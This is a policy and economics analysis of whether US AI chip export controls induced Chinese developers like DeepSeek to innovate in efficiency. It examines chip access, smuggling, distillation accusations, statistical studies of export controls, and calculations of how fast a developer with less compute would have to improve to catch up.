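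DeepSeek also refined its communication code. V4's experts work in small groups, and each group starts calculating as soon as its own data arrives, while data for other groups is still in transit. On general workloads, this overlap made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without it. The engineers concluded that V4-Pro needs only one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster connections bring diminishing returns. A control on connection speed alone would therefore hurt DeepSeek less than it did in 2022. However, the United States switched to limits on processing performance in 2023, and software cannot easily make up for those.

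V4 also dropped V3's limit on how many servers could process each token, perhaps because DeepSeek had better chips by then. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published in November 2026, is a forensic analysis of Chinese models' weights. Developers start training from random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of the pattern survive in the finished model. DePue searched for the settings that would reproduce those traces.

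DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, Blackwell-generation chips that need an American license for export to China. Nobody has reported such a license. Moonshot's earlier K2 and K2.5 matched the Hopper generation, which includes the H800s Moonshot had disclosed using. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

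The matches are far too strong to be chance. They identify the chip that created the starting weights, and DePue infers that the same chips probably did the training. DePue cautions that the matches don't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law.

If the inference is right, better chips contributed to China's progress in 2026. But the clusters were still small. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips and Kimi K3 2,000 to 3,000, with wide margins of error. The largest American cluster already had 200,000 H100s in early 2025, according to CSIS. Not every Chinese developer needed Blackwell chips. The newest readable models from Alibaba and Z.ai matched Hopper chips, and Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips.

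### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips have mostly run finished DeepSeek models rather than trained new ones. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training, which is far more complex.

The first large exception was post-training. A Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to a Shenzhen government statement covered by James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The technical paper *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers the same kind of post-training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. Doing this on such a large model is an achievement, but it came after the most demanding stage of training. Post-training took only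 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours. The share was probably higher for V4, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and merged them.

DeepSeek seems to be preparing to make more use of Huawei's Ascend chips. On September 30 it released Ascend versions of its main software tools, and in December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train its next-generation model, V5, on Ascend chips. The training is reportedly planned for 2027 on the Ascend 950, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026).

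Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. In the exchange they describe, Huawei supplies chips to DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs", and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes the chips useful. Besides economizing on American chips, a Chinese developer can help to build a substitute for them, a second kind of induced innovation that the efficiency claim leaves out. But training V5 is still only a plan, and the engineers who adapt software to Ascend chips have less time for other work.

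### Four readings from early 2025

Policy researchers drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek within weeks of its R1 release. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. It reasoned that scarce chips forced DeepSeek's engineers to use compute efficiently, while engineers with plenty of compute feel little pressure to do so. Once China makes its own leading chips, the article argued, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Part of this argument was explicitly conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. The article recommended that the United States outrun China through investment and an "innovation-friendly AI regulatory climate". Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors and stated that donations had not influenced the article.

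RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues for better export controls on the grounds that DeepSeek succeeded because the first rules had gaps. They allowed the H800, which matched the H100's performance. The government knew of this mistake within about a month but didn't fix it until October 2023. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions. Under effective rules, DeepSeek would have had to use the much slower H20s, and would have needed about 13,700 of them to match the computing power of V3's cluster.

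RAND also made three arguments against the idea that the controls had backfired. First, efficiency gains are normal in AI, where the compute needed for a given result has halved about every eight months. Second, scarce compute encourages efficiency but also limits experiments, and if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. Third, controls need time to take effect.

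The point about start-ups is the weakest of these. It refutes the idea that scarcity alone is enough, but Brookings didn't need to claim that. DeepSeek had talented engineers, ample money and thousands of chips, and scarcity might help a company like that more than it would help an ordinary start-up.

CSIS largely agreed with RAND, but conceded that Chinese developers had chosen efficiency research suited to the H800 because it was their most attractive path. It added that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so the chips that the controls kept out of China went to other buyers, mostly American. It also argued that American labs could apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more compute. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) found both that DeepSeek had exploited gaps in the controls and that constraints had encouraged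 innovation in areas that richer companies neglected.

The technical record supports this middle position better than Brookings' original one, although the claim about neglect is hard to check. V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B and needed about a tenth of the operations per token. That looks far ahead of RAND's trend, which implies an improvement of about 1.5 times over five months. But Meta had chosen a dense design, and other American labs kept their methods secret. CSIS reports that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques without publishing them.

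### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

In a July 2024 interview, before DeepSeek was famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that they had designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over 2,000.

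Liang also said that Chinese companies had to use two to four times as much compute to get the same results. CSIS attributes this to using the H800 instead of the H100. That explanation is hard to reconcile with RAND's statement that the two chips performed alike, and such a large gap could also reflect weaker methods or data.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic, at least in public. He told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his earlier worries about advanced chip production had eased. Four days earlier, Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had said that China still could not obtain the most advanced chipmaking technology, and that DeepSeek's success did not make computing power less important. In May 2025, Tencent's Wang Qi described limited computing resources as the most severe problem.

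All these speakers may have had motives to distort their accounts. Complaining of scarcity makes a developer's achievements look greater, excuses its delays and strengthens the case for state support or looser American rules. Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips, so it benefits when the government believes that alternative is close. Companies with restricted chips also have a reason to understate what they own. CSIS points out that if DeepSeek had said it used H100s, it would have been admitting to illegal activity.

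Liang's remark is still fairly persuasive. He said in the same interview that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money, so he was not obviously courting investors. His remark also fits DeepSeek's behavior in early 2025, when it stopped accepting new users for a time. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of computing capacity far more likely. In 2026 DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best American models by three to six months in reasoning. That was a candid assessment for a company to publish, though more favorable than CAISI's estimate of eight months.

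### Bought, rented and smuggled chips

For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the best. CSIS reports that Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023, although some of that revenue came from products with little use in AI. Nvidia later sold H20s, and since January 2026 it has been able to seek licenses to sell H200s. DePue's method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or an H200, so the chips behind a Hopper match in a 2026 model could all have been bought legally.

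Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report about a cluster of about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is at least twelve times the best estimate for Kimi K3's training run. Brookings named remote access as a weakness of the controls in January 2025. A developer that rents restricted chips avoids some of the scarcity that the efficiency claim depends on.

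Smuggling grew after it became harder to buy chips legally. There was almost no demand for smuggled chips while the H800 was legally on sale, according to reporting that CSIS cites. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines to deceive inspectors.

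A 2026 federal prosecution involves roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster cost about the same, but the cases are separate. If prosecutors are right about the scale, the hardware was enough to train several models like K3. The charges are only accusations, however, and we cannot tell from the total which developers used the servers or what they trained.

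### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has paid for, because the stronger model that produces the training data runs on American chips. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies allege that the companies used intermediaries to hide where requests came from and shared premium subscriptions among developers. According to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies also listed the American models each company targeted.

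China's commerce ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) notes that the two countries were about to hold talks, so both governments had a reason to take a firm line. CSIS confirms that every major American lab uses distillation. But those labs distill their own models to make smaller versions, while the agencies object to companies that copy a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

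The agencies' evidence supports a narrower conclusion than their wording suggests. They allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens. Even 10 billion would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pre-training, so distillation cannot have replaced that stage. It could matter much more in post-training, where a model can learn to reason from a small number of worked solutions. It could also spare a developer many failed experiments, because the developer can see what works from the stronger model's answers.

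Nobody has published a good measurement of distillation's effect. The U.S. agencies say it significantly shortens development and cuts training costs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

Early DeepSeek models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, which CSIS treats as strong evidence of distillation. A model could also learn that answer from ChatGPT conversations posted online, so the agencies' account of organized campaigns is better evidence, if accurate.

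### What DeepSeek might have done with more chips

The efficiency claim compares what happened with what would have happened if China had been free to buy chips, and a single company's history includes only the first. We can still work out how much scarcity would have had to help. Suppose that without controls DeepSeek had bought enough chips to fill the network it designed for V3, eight times as many as it had, and had used them equally well. In that case, scarcity helped V3 only if it led DeepSeek to methods more than eight times as efficient as those it would otherwise have chosen.

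Overlapping calculation with communication could at most double the speed of training, and 8-bit numbers could at most double the speed of calculation. If scarcity was the only reason DeepSeek adopted both, it gained at most a fourfold speedup and would have been better off with the extra chips. That conclusion changes if scarcity also led DeepSeek to use mixture of experts, which cut computation nearly tenfold compared with Llama. Google's earlier work makes this unlikely, but DeepSeek might have used the design less aggressively if it had owned more hardware.

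The calculation also covers only one model. DeepSeek can reuse its methods in every later model, so a company that lost ground in 2024 might regain some of it over several years. But more chips would have allowed more experiments in those years, some of which might have led to better methods.

DeepSeek is also an unusual company to generalize from, because people study it for its success, and a Chinese start-up that gave up for lack of chips would have published no technical report. A fair test would compare DeepSeek with an equally talented lab that had plenty of chips and equally open records. The leading American labs have the chips but publish much less about how they train their models.

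## Statistical evidence on export controls and algorithmic efficiency

Statistical studies compare many developers or companies, some more exposed to American restrictions than others, which avoids some of the limits of a single company's history. They suggest that restrictions changed what Chinese researchers and companies worked on, but their findings differ on whether companies invented more as a result. None measured how much compute Chinese AI developers saved because of the controls. We can at least use estimates of algorithmic progress to work out how much those developers would have had to save to make up for the missing chips.

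### Forks around four policy events

Developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, often make their own copy of a project, called a fork, to use or change it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts forks around four American policy events. Three were export controls, issued on October 7, 2022, October 17, 2023, and December 2, 2024. The other was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 9, 2022, which mainly subsidizes chip factories in the United States.

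For the five weeks on either side of the event, the researchers compared each week's forks (copies of a project) with those in the week before the event. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series associated with China and by 0.012 in the series associated with the United States. They also compared these changes with those in projects unrelated to language models, to allow for general swings in coding activity. The two series differed most around the rules that directly restricted chips.

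The study's main weakness is that it inferred a developer's country from the time of day. It assigned forks made from hour 0 through hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. In Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the hours assigned to China run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing and also cover the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. Whichever time zone the study used, the Chinese series gets 18 hours of each day and the American series gets six, so a worldwide surge of interest in language models would look mostly Chinese.

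The longer window probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The Chinese increase was about 12 times the American one. Even if the Chinese series started with three times as many forks, its percentage increase was still about four times as large. Other events could also have contributed. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls, inside the five-week window, and many developers would have copied language-model code that month even without the controls.

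Jin and colleagues describe the controls as "associated with" the growth of China's open AI projects and don't claim that the controls caused it. China's government had promoted open-source software before the chip controls, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to release open models. The study also has no comparison group of Chinese developers who could still buy any chip they wanted.

### Papers on saving compute

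The same study found that Chinese research moved toward saving compute after 2022. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for six topics: compressing models, fine-tuning only a small part of a model, running finished models faster, training more cheaply, using less memory, and running models on small devices. For each topic and quarter, they calculated

(China − US) in that quarter − (China − US) in the third quarter of 2022

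so a positive number means that China's count had risen relative to America's since just before the first broad chip controls. (A figure caption gives 2020 as the baseline year, but the data begin in 2022.)

Jin and colleagues interpret the result as a change in China's "relative research emphasis", but they used raw counts instead of shares. Suppose efficiency makes up 10 percent of AI research in both countries, and each starts with 1,000 papers. If China grows to 3,000 and the United States to 2,000, China's lead in efficiency papers rises from zero to 100 without any change in emphasis. China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly, so this could have affected the result. They also counted each author separately, so a paper with eight authors in China adds eight to the Chinese total, and larger teams would raise the count too.

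Some of the search terms have little to do with scarce AI chips. "Throughput", "adapter" and "IoT device" all count if they appear in the right context, but engineers would shrink models to fit on small devices even if they had unlimited access to Nvidia's best hardware. ChatGPT also appeared two months after the baseline quarter, and researchers everywhere then became more interested in running and adapting language models cheaply.

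Even a complete count of forks and papers would measure activity, not algorithmic efficiency. Making a fork takes one click, and many developers never work on the copy. A paper may describe a method that halves memory use in a laboratory test but that no major developer adopts. To measure efficiency gains, researchers would need to know how much compute Chinese and American developers used to reach the same capability, and how both amounts changed after the export controls.

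### Chinese companies under other restrictions

Economists have better data on an older export rule. In 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. The government had planned to cover 77 product categories but removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese manufacturers that had imported restricted products with those that had imported only products from the removed categories.

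The affected companies' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States, relative to the comparison group, and by 55.4 percent from all countries. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. The increase extended beyond technologies related to the restricted goods, so the companies were not only trying to copy what they could no longer buy. But their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent, which suggests that the extra invention did not fully make up for the lost imports.

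Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also responded, increasing their patent applications in related technologies by 361 percent, though only from about 0.02 per company a year to about 0.09. This result is relevant to Huawei because it suggests that controls can stimulate domestic makers of substitutes as well as the companies that need them.

The evidence for an increase in patents is stronger than the evidence for an increase in research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a similar unaffected one, the increase in patents was statistically significant, but the increase in research spending no longer was. A second method used a much smaller sample because it required companies with complete records, and the increase in total patents was not significant there either. The comparison group also differs systematically from the affected companies, because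 officials removed products partly for having less military value. If Beijing increased its support for militarily important technologies around 2007, that support could explain some of the measured effect.

Studies of the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods and technology, give conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, identified 182 listed Chinese companies in patent records and compared those listed from 2013 onward with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14 percent after adjusting for quality. The decline came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors, and companies that already had more patents had smaller declines.

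In contrast, *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that listing significantly increased both patents and research spending among companies traded on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity rose 16.58 percent the year after listing, partly because of government subsidies. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so a company whose sales fell by 14 percent would show about the same increase without spending more on research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed companies with similar ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in either research spending or intensity.

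The studies disagree partly because they examine different companies and restrictions. The 2007 rule cut off access to specific products, which importers could try to design around. Entity listing can also end a company's work with American inventors, so the company can lose a source of ideas as well as equipment. The chip controls resemble the 2007 rule because they restrict a product instead of naming companies, so the results of Liu and colleagues are more relevant to them. But advanced AI chips are much harder to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list.

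These results make it more credible that companies often do more research after losing an input, which is the weak version of the efficiency claim. They don't support the strong version, that the research makes up for the loss, because a 41 percent increase in patents can't be converted into an amount of compute saved.

### How fast efficiency rises

Efficiency in AI improves quickly with or without export controls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They described a model's capability, C, as

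C = k log F + b

where F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. When b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the result is e^1.77, or about 6.

The uncertainty is very large. To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series. One family implied a fourfold improvement a year and another a twentyfold one, and the full range was from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also assumed that better methods help small and large training runs equally.

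The most relevant number for a country that is behind may be how fast the compute needed to match an older model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. A reader commenting on the paper objected that the result depended mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. A follower can beat the efficiency of such models much more easily than it could match an efficient leader.

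Developers also attribute much of AI's progress to better methods. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that his fellow Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point on X the same day. But Kaplan also regards compute as vital for AI research.

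Both statements can be true because developers use compute to find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A developer with ten times a rival's research compute and the same amount of research labor would improve its methods 2.8 times as fast. The rival would need about 6.6 times as much labor to keep up. These numbers are only illustrative because the exponents used to calculate them are assumptions. AI systems now do some of the research labor, and running them also takes compute, so it is harder for a developer to make up for having fewer chips by hiring more people.

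If this is roughly right, it supports Feith's point that a developer with less compute can run fewer experiments, however strong its reasons to save compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also treats investment in compute as a source of algorithmic progress, so in its model a compute slowdown reduces capability both directly and by slowing improvement in methods.

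### Gains that grow with scale

A method can save a larger share of compute in a large training run than in a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, the design DeepSeek used in V3. In its example, mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

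*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested how common such gains are. Earlier research had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design. With estimates for untested changes included, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

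Researchers found most of the missing progress by comparing models at different scales. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one token after another. Developers then switched to transformers, which process many tokens at once during training. The researchers trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending this trend to 2023 compute levels, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360-fold, which is much closer to the earlier estimate.

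Gundlach and colleagues concluded that "larger players gain more from algorithms". A developer with little compute can adopt a published method and still gain less from it than a larger developer would. It may also miss a good method, because one that would save a lot of compute in a large run can look useless in a small test. This is a serious problem for the efficiency claim, since the developers with the most reason to save compute may be in the worst position to discover how to do so.

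The 352-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The study also covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. Leading Chinese developers also have enough compute to get most of the benefit from a method that works best at large scale, as V4-Pro used roughly 10^25 operations. Limited compute would be a greater handicap for China's smaller laboratories and for developers' test runs of new ideas.

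*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an explanation more favorable to the efficiency claim. Developers may have found methods that work better at large scale because they were rapidly increasing their compute and looking for ways to use it. Researchers who expected compute to stay scarce might have looked for different methods and found some that work well in small runs. This applies Hicks's theory of induced innovation to scale, and DeepSeek's work on doing more with each chip is consistent with it. But nobody has shown that enough such methods exist to make up for a big difference in compute.

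### Two developers with different amounts of compute

Suppose one developer has 10 units of training compute and another has 1, and that capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. Both start with an efficiency of 1. If each becomes six times as efficient in a year, the larger developer goes from 10 to 60 and the smaller from 1 to 6, so the larger one is still ahead by a factor of ten.

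The smaller developer can still reach the larger one's old position. At sixfold a year, it needs log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months, to get from 1 to 10. Much of the confusion about whether efficiency can replace chips comes from treating reaching a fixed level as the same as catching up with a developer that is also improving. Better methods will eventually bring a particular dangerous capability within reach of a developer with few chips, so export controls only delay it. But shared progress doesn't help the smaller developer overtake the larger one.

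To draw level, the smaller developer has to improve faster than its rival. If the larger one improves by a factor of g each year, then to catch up in T years the smaller one needs an annual factor of

g × 10^(1/T)

The table shows results for three values of g. The middle value is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and the highest is the lower end of the catch-up estimate.

| Larger developer's yearly gain | Smaller developer's lag if it gains the same | Yearly gain needed to catch up in 1 year | In 2 years | In 5 years |
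|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 30-fold | 9.5-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 60-fold | 19-fold | 9.5-fold |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 160-fold | 51-fold | 25-fold |

To catch up in two years, the smaller developer must multiply its efficiency each year by 3.2 times the larger developer's factor, whatever that factor is. To catch up in five years, it needs 1.6 times that factor. A talented company might meet the five-year requirement, but it would have to keep that advantage every year without its rival learning its methods.

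The table holds compute constant, which understates the efficiency gain the smaller developer needs to catch up. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's compute spending for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. If the larger developer's compute grew fourfold a year and the smaller one's doubled, the smaller one would need a 38-fold yearly gain in efficiency to catch up in two years, instead of the 19-fold gain needed with constant compute.

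Gains that grow with scale make the task even harder. In Davidson's hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in compute makes the method about 1.3 times as valuable. If both developers adopted it, the larger developer's advantage would grow from a factor of 10 to about 13.

The same arithmetic offers a rough check on the efficiency claim. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. If training compute differed by the same ratio and both countries' methods improved sixfold a year, Chinese models would trail American ones by about 13 months. In 2026 they trailed by 4.4 to 8.6 months on Epoch's index. More efficient Chinese methods could explain the smaller gap, but so could distillation, chips rented abroad, or American companies using a larger share of their chips to serve customers. Faster progress in both countries' methods could also explain it. With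 16-fold annual improvement, the predicted lag would be 8.4 months even if Chinese methods were no better than American ones.

### How Chinese methods reach American developers

An efficiency gain narrows the gap only while the other side lacks it. Suppose the smaller developer starts at a tenfold disadvantage and finds a method that triples its efficiency. Its disadvantage falls to a factor of 3.3. If it then publishes the method and the larger developer adopts it, the disadvantage returns to a factor of 10, or more if the method works better at large scale.

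Chinese developers publish a great deal. DeepSeek's reports, for example, describe its model designs, number formats and communication methods in enough detail for engineers elsewhere to reproduce much of the work. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies also use these models. A mention does not prove that an American lab adopted a Chinese training method, since researchers may name a model only because they tested something on it.

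American patents, by contrast, often mention models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but rarely Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate how much American businesses rely on them. Companies may also avoid those models in products they want to patent. Either way, a patent search wouldn't show whether an American lab had read DeepSeek's paper and rewritten its training code.

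Less know-how flows openly from American companies to Chinese ones, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that keeping methods secret slows developers with less compute, although they can still advance as long as some improvements spread through the field. American companies get Chinese methods for free while keeping many of their own secret, and the state transparency laws don't change this.

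Distillation and hiring make the exchange less one-sided than it appears from published research. Some Chinese methods are also less useful to American labs. For example, a developer with better chips doesn't need DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800's slow connections. But methods that reduce the number of operations help every developer, and a company with ten times the compute can apply them to a much larger model.
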